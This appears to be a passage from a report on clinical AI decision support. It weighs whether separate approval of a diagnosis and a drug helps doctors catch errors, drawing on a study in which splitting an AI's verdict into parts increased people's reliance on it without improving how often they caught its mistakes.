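In the two-step procedure described earlier, the doctor approves the diagnosis and the drug separately. The second screen could show the drug's consequences and alternatives instead of repeating the evidence for atrial fibrillation. The doctor should also be able to mark the diagnosis as uncertain, or ask for a missing fact before deciding on the drug.

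Separate approval is a plausible safeguard, but no published experiment seems to have compared it with a single approval. Hossain and colleagues asked for one decision on each request, and no request came with a diagnosis.

One result suggests that dividing an AI's advice into parts could backfire. Mishra and colleagues showed half of their 240 car buyers only an overall verdict on each price. The other half also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications.

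| | Overall verdict only | Overall verdict and its parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed right advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Overrode wrong advice when the parts agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice when the parts disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Showing the parts made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its errors. The averages imply that c moved from about −0.4 to −0.5 while d′ stayed at about 0.3. People seem to have treated agreement between the parts as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed. Both partial verdicts also came from the same language model, so they weren't independent. People made no use of the warning when the parts disagreed.

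People might similarly see two green ticks, one for the diagnosis and one for the drug, as two reasons to go ahead. The comparison is imperfect, because the car buyers saw two answers to the same question, whereas a diagnosis and a drug answer different questions. But it suggests that the second screen shouldn't present the accepted diagnosis as support for the drug.

A second button may also achieve little without new information, because a doctor who sees the same screen twice could easily click twice.

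Researchers could test whether separate evidence and a separate approval help doctors catch wrong drugs. They would show doctors correct diagnoses, some paired with the right drug and some with the wrong one. Four groups of doctors would approve the diagnosis and drug either together or one at a time, with or without evidence specific to the drug. If the evidence helped just as much with a single approval, hospitals could add it to their existing screens without requiring a second approval.
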